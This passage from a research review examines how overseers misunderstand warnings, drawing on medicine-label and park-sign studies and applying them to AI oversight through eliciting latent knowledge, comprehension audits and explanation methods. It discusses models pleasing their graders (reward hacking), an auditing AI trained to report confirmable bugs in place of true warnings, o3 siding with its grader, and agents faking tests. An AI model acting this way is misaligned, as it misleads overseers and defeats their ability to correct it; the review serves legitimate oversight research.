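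Another study asked older patients how many tablets a day they would take if the label read "Take one tablet every 6 hours". Only 22% of 37 people gave the right answer, which is four. The instruction uses only easy words, but the reader has to realise that the doses continue through the night.

Plain language also did little to improve comprehension of a warning about birth defects in a study of 132 women who were pregnant, breastfeeding or of childbearing age. The comprehension rate was 76% for the standard text, 79% for a simplified text, and 94% for the simplified text with a picture. Vocabulary was therefore probably not the main obstacle, but the study doesn't establish whether the picture supplied a missing idea or just made the message easier to take in.

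Wolf and colleagues blamed the poor results for the worst label in the table on its choice of words, its length and the number of steps it involved. A patient might not know the word "antacid", might lose track of the list, or might not realize that one medicine can interfere with another. Hwang, Tram and Knarr (2005), in *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels*, found a similar divide between simple and complex labels. All 130 of their patients in Toronto correctly interpreted three of the five labels, but only 34–55% of interpretations of the two most complex ones were completely correct.

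Kim, Suh and colleagues (2022) found in *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information* that 375 Korean adults misunderstood 9% of prescription instructions and 20% of the words on labels for over-the-counter medicines.

Most of these studies would not detect a missing concept if the reader could restate the label. A patient who explains the Dutch label as "don't drink milk with it" has restated it accurately, but may not know what to do about yogurt. A better test would also include a question about a food that the label doesn't mention.

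### When longer warnings help

Explaining a hazard can help readers with cases that a warning doesn't mention. *Expository Warnings in Public Recreation and Tourism Spaces* (Towner, 2019) describes what can happen without an explanation. In 2016 an alligator killed a two-year-old boy at a Disney resort in Florida, where signs prohibited swimming but did not mention alligators. The boy was standing at the edge of the water, no more than ankle-deep, and bending down to fill a bucket, which few parents would call swimming. The official report on his death noted that alligators routinely hunt along the shore. A visitor who thought the rule was about drowning would have had no reason to keep a child away from the water's edge.

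To test whether more explanation helps, Towner used the wording of two signs about bison from Yellowstone National Park. The short one read "DANGER" and "DO NOT APPROACH WILDLIFE". The long one described the size, speed and unpredictability of bison, compared their speed with a person's, and mentioned that they had gored visitors. In an online survey, 303 people each saw one sign in a plain layout and described in their own words what it meant. Towner sorted the 291 usable answers by how far they went beyond the sign:

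| Type of answer | Short sign | Long sign |
|---|---|---|
| Only repeated its key words | 25% | 9% |
| Applied it to a new situation or a specific action | 8% | 20% |

About two-thirds of the people in each group rephrased the sign without applying it to anything new. The longer sign helped, but four out of five people who read it still did not apply it. Some may have been able to, but they were asked only what the sign meant.

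The signs differed in content as well as length, so the study doesn't show that longer warnings are better. It also didn't measure whether the conclusions people drew were sound. One answer that counted as applying the warning was that wild animals can be dangerous "if they're not used to having people around", so you shouldn't go up to them or pet them. The advice is right, but the reason could be dangerous in Yellowstone, where bison are often close to visitors and injure more of them than any other animal does.

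Adding information to a label or sign can also make people take in less of the rest. *Consumer Processing of Hazard Warning Information* (Magat, Viscusi and Huber, 1988) reports an experiment with 957 consumers, who remembered less about how to use a product when its label included more information about risks. Towner cites research showing that visitors spend only 10 to 15 seconds on a trail sign and pay less attention to each message when a sign has more than two.

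The choice of extra words probably matters more than their number. "Alligators hunt here" adds only three words to "No swimming", but it lets a parent work out that paddling is dangerous too. It is harder for the writer to know that the reader hasn't thought of alligators. Towner's sources point out that people who live in Florida know alligators are in nearly every body of fresh water there, while visitors from Nebraska may not.

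### Warnings that conflict with what readers know

Readers fill gaps in a warning with what they already know. *Comprehension of explicit and implicit warning information in younger and older adults* (2001) tested 85 people on real product warnings. They could recognise information that a warning stated outright, but did less well with information they had to infer. The older participants still believed they understood such warnings fairly well.

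Bowles summarises later experiments by Hancock, Fisk and Rogers, in which people trying to recall a warning often recalled an inference they had made instead. If asked about the label afterwards, the boat passenger might sincerely report that it had warned them about the propeller.

Hancock and colleagues also compared warnings that agreed with people's knowledge of a product with warnings that conflicted with it. Adams (2006) used a similar design in *Inferences and the role of prior knowledge*. Younger and older adults read short passages, some of which resembled real warnings while others said the opposite. A reversed warning might advise people to store a product near heat. They then judged whether statements about each passage were true.

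Accuracy was generally lower for the reversed warnings. Younger adults still did better on statements the passage made outright than on those they had to infer. Older adults did poorly on both, so stating the information outright was not enough for them. They also referred to their own knowledge and experience more often than younger adults did, especially when they got a reversed warning wrong.

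Doubting a label that contradicts a lifetime of experience is usually sensible, and the reversed warnings were false. But the same habit could lead a reader to misread a true warning about something new. For example, an overseer who had repaired dozens of scoring bugs might read "the script is working correctly, and that is why the scores are rising" and still look for a bug.

### What carries over to an AI's reports

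These studies suggest that developers should measure comprehension and adherence separately. A developer can't tell from records of how often overseers follow an AI's advice whether they understood it, just as Google could not have learned from its adherence figures that people were thinking of viruses. To measure comprehension, a developer could ask about a case that the report doesn't mention. In the training example, the developer might ask whether the scores would still be rising if the script were perfect. An overseer who thought the warning was about a bug would probably answer no. Recording which wrong answers people choose could also help, because these can reveal the belief that a better warning would have to correct.

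Other findings may not carry over to AI oversight. Patients all get the same label and can't question it, whereas an overseer can ask an AI what it means, and the AI can write a different report for each reader. Overseers might therefore do better than the readers in these studies, provided they realise that they need to ask, which the boat passenger would not have.

People who write public warnings can test them on hundreds of readers first, although Wogalter and colleagues note that very few have done so. The international standard they cite requires 67% of the public to understand a safety symbol, and the American one requires 85%. By contrast, an AI may write a warning about a new fault for a single overseer who has to act on it that day. Developers could test how well overseers understand the AI's warnings about past faults, but this would not guarantee that overseers understand the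 next warning.

In these studies, experts already understood the dangers, which is the biggest difference from an AI warning about a fault that no person yet understands. Researchers could mark an answer wrong because pharmacists knew how to take the medicine, and Google could reasonably steer people towards the blue button because its engineers knew which choice was safer. Nobody could mark an overseer's answers about the AI's warning with the same confidence. If the AI made its preferred choice the blue button, many more overseers might choose it, whether or not it was right.

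## Where does the problem arise in training and overseeing AI?

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements of their answers, so the people who read an AI's warnings also help to shape them. If those people lack a concept, training could teach the AI to answer as if it lacked the concept too. The Alignment Research Center worked out the theory behind this worry in 2021.

### The diamond and the camera

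In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after a possible series of actions. The AI then takes the actions whose predicted video people like best. Many of its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge those plans only by the video. They would approve a plan that replaced the diamond with a convincing fake as readily as one that stopped a thief.

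To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the swap. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because the predictor uses it but doesn't report it. To extract it, they would add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

Developers could train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure what happened. But two very different reporters would give the same answers in all of these cases:

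- A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that as its answer.

They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when people most need the answer. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

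A direct translator becomes harder to train as the AI's concepts diverge from human ones. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning to map between the two as the core difficulty. In an easy case, the predictor records what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The translator only has to find the points where the diamond is and choose the description that fits. But if the predictor represents the world as physical fields, the translator has to identify atoms, then molecules, then solid objects before it can identify a diamond. Each step makes the translator more complicated, while the human simulator gets no more complicated because it only has to reproduce human reasoning. A training method that favours simple solutions could therefore favour the human simulator.

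Better training data would help with some of the cases that fool people. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. An operator secretly exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The observer could have thought of flaw 9, just as the investigators in New York could have thought of West Nile virus. If the operator labels this case, a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong, while a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws gets it right. The second reporter may still miss an attack that uses physics no person understands, which nobody could have labelled for the training data.

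Christiano and colleagues argued that AI assistants might not be able to teach people the missing physics first, because training can find patterns that make good predictions without explaining them, and finding the same patterns in a form people can understand might take much more computing power. They also considered ways to penalise the human simulator during training, but found a possible failure in each. Christiano still put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at about 50%.

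### Facts that people have no concept for

Christiano and colleagues aim for "narrow" elicitation, which means getting the reporter to correctly answer questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. They don't require it to teach people new concepts, and would accept the answer that an event happened by chance if the true explanation involves something people can't conceive of.

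For example, suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have influenced his neurons. The reporter may call the number random, because people expect no explanation for a random number. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine makes him say "Paris", the reporter must not say that he learned the answer at school. People would usually explain his answer that way, and here they would be wrong. The reporter therefore has to tell people when their usual explanation is false, even if it can't give them the correct one.

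This would be enough for a good decision in the training example. The overseer could ask whether the scores were rising because the model was getting better at the task, and then whether a scoring bug explained the rise. An honest reporter would answer "no" to both. If the overseer repaired the script when there was a bug and halted the run when they couldn't identify the fault, their expected cost would be 0.18 per run, the same as with full understanding. They still wouldn't know to change the grader before retraining the model. They would also have to think to ask the second question, because the first answer alone would lead them to blame the script.

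Narrow elicitation doesn't cover every danger. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. If nobody could understand how the advertisement worked, the reporter might treat its effect as chance. They suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the viewer seen other, equally acceptable advertisements. If only this advertisement produced a passion for paperclips, people could be suspicious of it without understanding the mechanism. They consider this their best current guess rather than a worked-out method.

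Before this work, Christiano discussed a simpler proposal, in which an AI would explain each action to help its overseer judge it. He objected that an AI can learn complicated patterns from its training data, and that hints may not be enough to reveal them to the overseer. The overseer could reject every action they didn't understand, but would then lose actions that work for reasons people have not discovered.

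Later research has made more progress on knowledge that models fail to express than on concepts that people lack. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can estimate whether their answers are correct, and that researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that track whether a statement is true. It proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that the model will learn to answer as an ideal evaluator would want. Researchers can check such methods most easily on questions whose answers they already know, but those questions don't involve concepts that people lack.

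### What training rewards

The reasoning about the diamond also applies to an AI trained to write warnings. Suppose the auditing AI inspects a run in which the model is pleasing its grader. A rater gives the AI's warning 1 point if they can confirm it and −1 if they can't, or gives 0 if the AI says nothing. The rater doesn't know about grader-pleasing and checks every warning by searching the scoring script, where they find a minor bug with probability q.

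| What the auditing AI reports | Average score from a rater without the concept |
|---|---|
| The model is pleasing its grader | −1 |
| There is a scoring bug | q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1 |
| Nothing | 0 |

The warning about grader-pleasing never scores better than the other two options. If q is more than one half, reporting a scoring bug scores best. A rater who could recognise grader-pleasing would instead give the true warning 1 point, which no other option could beat.

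Over many runs, reinforcement learning would therefore lead the auditing AI to report bugs more often and grader-pleasing less often. Raters would confirm a growing share of its warnings, which would look like an improvement, but they would receive fewer of the warnings that might have prompted them to learn the concept. This could happen even if the AI did not intend to deceive anyone.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and developers might prevent the outcome. Raters could give 0 instead of −1 to warnings they can't assess. The true warning would then score as well as silence, but so would an invented fault that nobody could check. Developers could also delay scoring until they had seen how the model performed, but someone would then have to connect poor performance to a warning they hadn't understood.

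Unfamiliar faults may also be too rare in training for the scores on them to affect the AI's behavior much. Its response to them would then depend on what it learned from familiar faults. It might have learned to report what it finds or to report what raters will confirm, and the scores on familiar faults would not show which.

Researchers could test the argument directly by training two copies of a model to write warnings. Raters who had learned about a particular fault would score one copy, and raters who hadn't would score the other. If the argument is right, the second copy would report the fault less often. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

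In a test of broken promises by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 changed its behaviour by 78 percentage points depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. A version from earlier in the same training run changed by only 16 points (40% compared with 24%). Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers on neutral matters such as which quotation marks to use. Its choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

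These results suggest that training can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. They don't show that the model would suppress an unfamiliar warning, because the preferences in the tests were easy to understand and the versions tested had no safety training. The method also depends on the model having the same concept of a grader as the researchers. Højmark and colleagues think this is likely, because it is useful for a capable model to represent whatever assigns its reward.

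### How developers review agents' work

Software developers already oversee AI agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents for their jobs. These developers configured agents before giving them work, planned tasks with them, monitored them as they ran, and reviewed the results. The developers found agents' code difficult to review, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

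A test can reveal only the kinds of failure it checks for. A developer who sees all the tests pass may draw a conclusion the tests don't support, like the readers who filled gaps in AI explanations. An agent that learned to satisfy the tests instead of doing the task would also pass them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so the study is better evidence of what experienced users do than of how common each practice is.

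*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares how people reviewed code in open-source projects from 224 organisations in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and in the nine months to June 2026. In the later period, people still reviewed about 80% of code changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared after weighting by contributor.

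The decline was clearer for 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of the changes from such accounts in early 2024, but the rate later fell below 30%. In projects active throughout the study, the rate fell less, to a median of 40%.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers may therefore have written about as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had fewer problems.

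Leading AI companies rely even more heavily on AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Testing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for AI research instead of the code or models they produce. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting similar to a thesis defence. Those people would have too little notice to study and could not use AI to answer. The auditors would try to establish what those people had understood when they approved the work.

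The contributors would need to thoroughly understand the work's design, how its code behaves and the process they followed, and be familiar with the results and how they analysed them. Each important aspect would need at least one contributor who understood it, but nobody would have to understand everything. They also would not have to explain a model's internal workings or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry already understands.

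Auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the contributors would have to pause development and any release that depended on the work until they corrected the problem. After repeated fails, the company would withdraw affected releases, add safeguards and suspend the responsible unit's permission to release anything.

A small random sample could reveal a widespread problem. If 25% of projects would fail an audit, the probability that 17 randomly chosen projects would all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need to check 90 projects to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the audits at an AI company and say the grading criteria need refinement.

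The overseer in the training example might pass such an audit. They could explain how the scoring script worked, why they had repaired it and how the scores had changed. An auditor who knew about reward-seeking might ask whether the overseer had considered it. But an auditor could not ask about a fault that nobody had discovered, and the audit would not require the overseer to know about it. That limit is reasonable, since otherwise everyone would fail, but it means the audits can find only gaps that an auditor can recognise.

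European law sets a less detailed standard. Once it applies, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much overseers must understand.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers can intervene effectively only if they understand when action is necessary and have the power to take it. The overseer of the training run met both conditions but still chose the wrong action, because they could tell that something was wrong without knowing what it was. The paper also recommends sharing oversight among people who check individual outputs, developers who look for wider patterns, and compliance officers. This makes it more likely that someone has the necessary concept, but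 that person can apply it only if they see the original warning and not a colleague's note saying "scoring problem".

### Handing oversight to another model

Developers who can't keep up with an AI's work can ask another model to review it. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues says there is now little choice but to do this. Such a review could solve the problem of a missing concept if the second model has the concept and can act on it.

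However, models can have blind spots in common. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models that read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed its own. The oracles presumably had concepts of Italian food and submarines, so this is evidence of a shared blind spot rather than a missing concept. Still, the result suggests that a second model may be least reliable where it is most similar to the first.

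Even if the second model understands the fault, it may have to explain it to a person. If it summarizes the fault only as "a problem with the scores", that person would understand no more than the overseer did at first. Developers could avoid this by letting the second model stop training runs itself, but they would then have to decide whether to trust its judgement.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models choose between proposals for AI safety research, a kind of judgement that developers might want to delegate. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice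 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Almost all the models scored so close to 50% that they could have been guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The ranking of individual models is uncertain because, with so few pairs, each score had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

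The test measures agreement with researchers' judgement, not whether a model has a particular concept. A model could understand every idea in two proposals and still weigh their merits differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of this in pairs of proposals that addressed the same question, where models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each proposal answered it. Fable 5 did better on pairs that addressed different questions, agreeing with the researchers 69% of the time. To test for a missing concept, developers would have to check whether a model could distinguish cases of a fault from similar cases that lack it, and choose the right response to each.

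### Too much to read, or too little understood?

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of AI-written work will overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. Their review data support this, as do the kinds of failure they want people to catch, such as unfinished code, faked tests and destructive actions. Most developers would probably recognise these if they looked carefully. For routine code review, too much work and too little attention therefore seem to be bigger obstacles today than missing concepts.

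The distinction affects which remedies will work. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more carefully and relied less on automation. Accountability could help a developer who has stopped reading code, but in the training example it might only make the overseer search the scoring script more thoroughly.

Overseers who have too much work to read can also end up missing concepts. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library's concepts less well and were less able to read and debug code. Developers who leave most of the reading to AI may therefore learn fewer of the concepts they need to understand its warnings. They will also depend more on those warnings, because they have not read the work themselves.

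Comprehension audits could help separate the two problems. When contributors fail to explain part of their work, auditors give them time to correct the gap and then test them again. A contributor who had not read the code should do much better the second time. If a contributor has studied the code carefully and still gives the same wrong explanation, they may be missing a concept that more time with the code may not supply.

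## How can a system find out which alternatives its overseer lacks?

An overseer who has never thought of grader-pleasing can't tell the auditing AI that they lack the concept, so the AI has to infer the gap from what the overseer asks, answers or does. The most exact method comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for robots and other machines.

### Working back from a question

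*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) considers a robot that announces a plan and a user who asks why it doesn't do something else instead. The user's alternative is called the foil. People don't usually suggest plans that they expect to fail, so the foil gives the robot information about what the user doesn't know.

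The robot's model of its task contains propositions, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "the battery is above 75%". It also contains actions, each with the propositions it requires and those it changes. The user's model is the same, except that it lacks some propositions and every requirement that mentions them. As a result, some plans that would fail appear to the user to work.

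The system doesn't know which propositions the user is missing, so it considers all the possible user models. These form a lattice, a diagram with the robot's full model at the bottom and the least informed models at the top. Each line in it joins two models that differ by one proposition. When the user proposes a foil, the system takes four steps:

1. It discards every model in which the foil would fail, because a user with that model would not have proposed it.
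2. It takes the least informed of the remaining models.
3. It searches for the smallest set of propositions that would make the foil fail if the user knew them.
4. It explains those propositions and how they affect the robot's actions.

*Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) applies this to a Mars rover that has to collect a rock sample. Sampling requires a battery charge above 75%, and the rover has less, so it plans to drive to its lander, recharge, drive to the rock and take the sample. An operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock.

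The operator might be missing any of five propositions: whether the charge is above 25%, above 50% and above 75%, whether the sample store is full, and whether the solar panels are active. Each could be present or missing, so there are up to 2⁵ = 32 possible models. The system discards the half that include the 75% proposition, because the direct plan fails in them. The least informed model that remains has none of the five, and adding the 75% proposition is enough to make the direct plan fail. The system therefore explains only that sampling needs a charge above 75%, that the battery is below this, and that the rover can recharge at the lander.

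An engineer might instead ask why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock and recharge there from its solar cells. Explaining the 75% requirement would not answer this question, because the engineer's plan already includes a way to meet it. The system has to explain that the solar panels are inactive. The rover's plan is the same in both cases, but the two questions reveal different gaps in the engineer's understanding.

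The system can safely write its explanation for the least informed user who might have asked the question. Knowing more of the true requirements can only rule out more plans, so an explanation that refutes the foil for this user also refutes it for anyone better informed. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the shortest explanation for the least informed user is also the shortest one for the actual user.

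### Finding the shortest explanation

The search becomes harder when a user proposes several foils at once, because refuting them all may take more than one proposition. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that deciding whether an explanation with a given number of propositions exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as set cover, the standard problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the items are foils, and each proposition covers the foils it refutes.

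A faster, approximate method repeatedly picks the proposition that refutes the most remaining foils per change the user would have to make to their model. In Sreedharan and colleagues' tests on rover problems with 12 missing concepts and four foils, the exact search took 204 seconds on average and the approximate one took 49. The approximate explanations required 5% more changes. Explaining everything would have required about 193 changes, compared with about 11 for the shortest explanations. A computer generated the foils, so these tests measure the search and not whether people understood the explanations.

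### Users with false beliefs or different concepts

The 2018 method assumes that the user's model is incomplete but not false. This assumption fails for the overseer of the training run, who wrongly believes that a scoring bug is raising the scores. Someone with a false belief may propose a plan for a reason unrelated to any missing proposition, so the plan no longer reveals exactly what they are missing.

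In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues extended the method to such users. The system assumes that the user could be wrong about any proposition and fully explains each one it needs to refute the foil. It therefore doesn't need to identify the user's mistake, but the explanation may be much longer and include things the user already knows. The method still assumes that the robot's model contains every concept the user has.

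*Bridging the Gap* (2020) deals with AI systems whose internal workings don't correspond to human concepts at all. The system tries to explain its decisions using a list of concepts supplied by the user. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), a typical answer is that the user's preferred action is impossible because a certain condition is not met, or that it would cost more. The system can also detect when the list is insufficient. If an auditing AI can't explain why repairing the script would fail using only the concepts its overseer has listed, the overseer needs a new concept.

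### When nobody asks

The rover's operator asks a question because the detour looks odd. The auditing AI could use the same method if it recommended halting the run and the overseer asked, "Why not repair the script and carry on?" That plan appears to work only to someone who is not considering grader-pleasing, so the question would reveal which alternative the overseer lacks. But an overseer told that the scores are rising "for the wrong reason" already has an explanation that seems to fit, so they ask nothing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, cites evidence that developers can struggle to tell whether AI work is correct while remaining confident in their judgement.

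Other methods need less from users but still tend to start with a request from them. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a language model uses the user's query to predict how their picture of the world differs from the robot's. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) predicts which alternative a user of a home automation system had expected. The result is a predicted foil, an alternative that a system predicts, without asking, that its reader has in mind. A later section covers whether people learn more when an explanation names a predicted foil.

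Herbold and colleagues' system ranks the rules that could have run instead of the one that did. A rule ranks higher if:

- its conditions resemble those of the rule that ran
- the user wrote it
- it runs often
- the system has explained it to this user before

For example, a rule for the fan shares two of the three conditions in a rule for the air conditioning, so their similarity is 2/3. Someone who expected the fan may be confused when the air conditioning comes on. By the same logic, an overseer who wrote the scoring script and has often repaired it probably expects a bug. The auditing AI could predict this before sending its warning and compare the predicted foil with the fault it has found.

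An AI can also treat an action as a foil. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with 28 students playing a puzzle game. Players had to turn on a switch before they could push a box, but the game did not tell them this. When a player attempted an impossible move, the system treated the player's moves so far as the foil and explained why they had failed, without waiting for a question. Half the players received explanations that left out irrelevant details. They finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other half, and reported less mental effort.

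In the game, an impossible move fails at once, but a repaired script appears to work, so the auditing AI would have to recognise from its own knowledge that the repair would not solve the problem. It could do this sooner by asking overseers to state their plans before they act.

### Predicting from earlier answers

Tutoring software has long estimated what students know from their earlier answers. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews these methods, which researchers call knowledge tracing. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, keeps a separate probability for each skill. If p is the current probability that a student has the skill, s is the chance that someone with the skill slips and answers wrongly, and g is the chance that someone without it guesses correctly, then after a right answer

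new probability = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

Suppose an auditing AI thinks it equally likely that an overseer has or lacks the concept of grader-pleasing. It describes a past run and asks the overseer which of four faults the run had. If an overseer with the concept answers wrongly with probability s = 0.1, and one without it answers correctly with probability g = 0.25, a right answer raises the probability that the overseer has the concept from 50% to 78%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 12%. The full method also allows for the overseer learning between questions.

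The overseer has no extra work to do when a new warning arrives, because the AI has already made its estimate. But the AI can estimate the overseer's mastery only of concepts it has asked about, and nobody has answered questions about a fault that the AI discovered this morning. According to the review, an estimate of mastery also does not reveal misconceptions. A 12% probability of mastery suggests that the overseer lacks the concept, but not that they will blame the script.

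### Asking the reader to restate the warning

The simplest check is to ask overseers whether they understood, but their answers may be misleading. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati had people read explanations of a travel plan and then answer questions about it. People who saw the full model behind the plan took 394 seconds on average to reach a correct answer, compared with 238 seconds for those who saw a simplified one. Yet 90% of the full-model group found the explanation satisfying, compared with 85% of the simplified-model group. The groups were too small for the difference in satisfaction to mean much, but satisfaction did not reveal which explanation was harder to use. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that when people talked with language models, their gains in confidence and knowledge depended on different things.

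Doctors and nurses use a better check called teach-back. They ask patients to explain instructions in their own words, correct any mistakes, and ask again. In a randomised study of emergency patients with limited health literacy, Griffey and colleagues (2015) found that teach-back improved patients' comprehension of their medication, self-care and follow-up instructions. It did not improve patients' perception of how well they had understood, so asking them to rate their own understanding would have missed the benefit.

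Schillinger and colleagues (2003), in *Closing the Loop*, recorded doctors' conversations with diabetic patients who had low health literacy. The doctors checked patients' recall or understanding for only 12% of the new concepts they introduced. Patients whose doctors did check were more likely to have good control of their blood sugar, but this is weak evidence that checking helped, because the estimate was very imprecise and doctors who check may also be better doctors in other ways.

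Teach-back can reveal that a reader missed part of a message or reversed its meaning. It is less reliable at revealing missing concepts, as with the medicine labels. An overseer might accurately restate a warning as "The scores are going up, but not for a reason we want, so I shouldn't trust them," and then go looking for a bug. Language models can fluently reword almost any sentence, so a good paraphrase from one is even weaker evidence of understanding.

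A stricter test is to ask the overseer for a prediction or a plan. Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, developed a way to choose such questions automatically. In their example, a worker is used to an older robot. The new one can topple over unless it crouches and tucks in its arm before moving, but the worker may not know about either requirement. The robot asks the worker how to get it from room A to room B. There are four possible answers:

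| Worker's answer | Requirements the worker knows about |
|---|---|
| Move | Neither |
| Crouch, then move | Crouching |
| Tuck the arm, then move | Tucking |
| Crouch, tuck the arm, then move | Both |

The question works because any answer must use moving, the action in doubt, and because it doesn't give the answer away by mentioning crouching or tucking. Grover and colleagues assume that the worker's model is on the robot's list and that the worker proposes the best plan they can think of. A busy worker who knew about the arm but left it out of the answer would appear not to know about it.

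For the training run, the system can ask, "What would you do before letting this run continue?" If the overseer answers "repair the script," the system can tell that the overseer lacks the concept of grader-pleasing without having mentioned it.

### A question with informative wrong answers

Open answers take time to write and can be difficult to interpret. The auditing AI could instead offer a choice of answers, each of which would seem right to someone who had misread the warning in a particular way. After warning that the scores are rising for the wrong reason, it might ask:

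> Suppose you check the scoring script and find that it has been correct all along. We then give the trained model new tasks. The same grader scores its answers, and human experts mark them separately. How would you expect the results to compare with those from the model before training?

| Answer | How the overseer probably understood the warning |
|---|---|
| A. Higher scores from the grader and better marks from the experts | The only wrong reason they can think of is a scoring bug. Without one, they conclude that the model has really improved. |
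| B. No improvement in either | They think the model memorised answers to its training tasks, which would not help it with new ones. |
| C. Higher scores from the grader but no better marks from the experts | They have considered that the model may be pleasing its grader. |
| D. I can't tell from the warning | They may realise that the warning fits more than one fault. |

Answer A contradicts the warning, because a real improvement would not be a wrong reason for the scores to rise, so the AI has a specific mistake to correct. Answer B shows a different gap. Telling this overseer that the script is sound would not help, because they have never blamed it.

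D is arguably the best answer, because "wrong reason" doesn't specify the fault. An overseer who chooses D could be the one in the earlier calculation, who halts the run because they know that "fault" can mean something worse than a bug. Someone who hasn't thought about the question could also choose D, so the AI should ask which possibilities they have in mind. If well-informed overseers keep choosing D, the warning is too vague.

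Answer C suggests that the overseer has the concept but doesn't prove it. They may have guessed, or got the idea from reading the answer. The AI can reduce the second risk by asking the overseer to make a prediction in their own words before it shows the choices. It should also ask what they would change before retraining the model. Someone who has the concept should mention what the grader rewards.

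Tempting wrong answers also make a right answer stronger evidence that the overseer has the concept. In the knowledge-tracing example, a right answer raised that probability to only 78%, because someone without the concept had a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. If the wrong answers were so tempting that only 5% of people without the concept avoided them, a right answer would raise the probability to 95%.

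The weakness of this method is that someone has to think of the likely misreadings first. Experts often can't, because of the curse of knowledge. Developers could collect them by asking overseers open questions about past warnings and using the most common mistakes as choices.

### Keeping track of what the user knows

A test question checks one warning, whereas *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model continually track what its user knows and use this to help them understand the model. This approach, called "agentic interpretability", has three core properties: the model takes the initiative instead of only answering questions, it explains things over many turns of conversation, and it maintains a picture of the user's knowledge and likely misconceptions while the user builds a picture of the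 model. The model's picture of the user can be implicit in the conversation or an explicit map of what they have understood and what confuses them.

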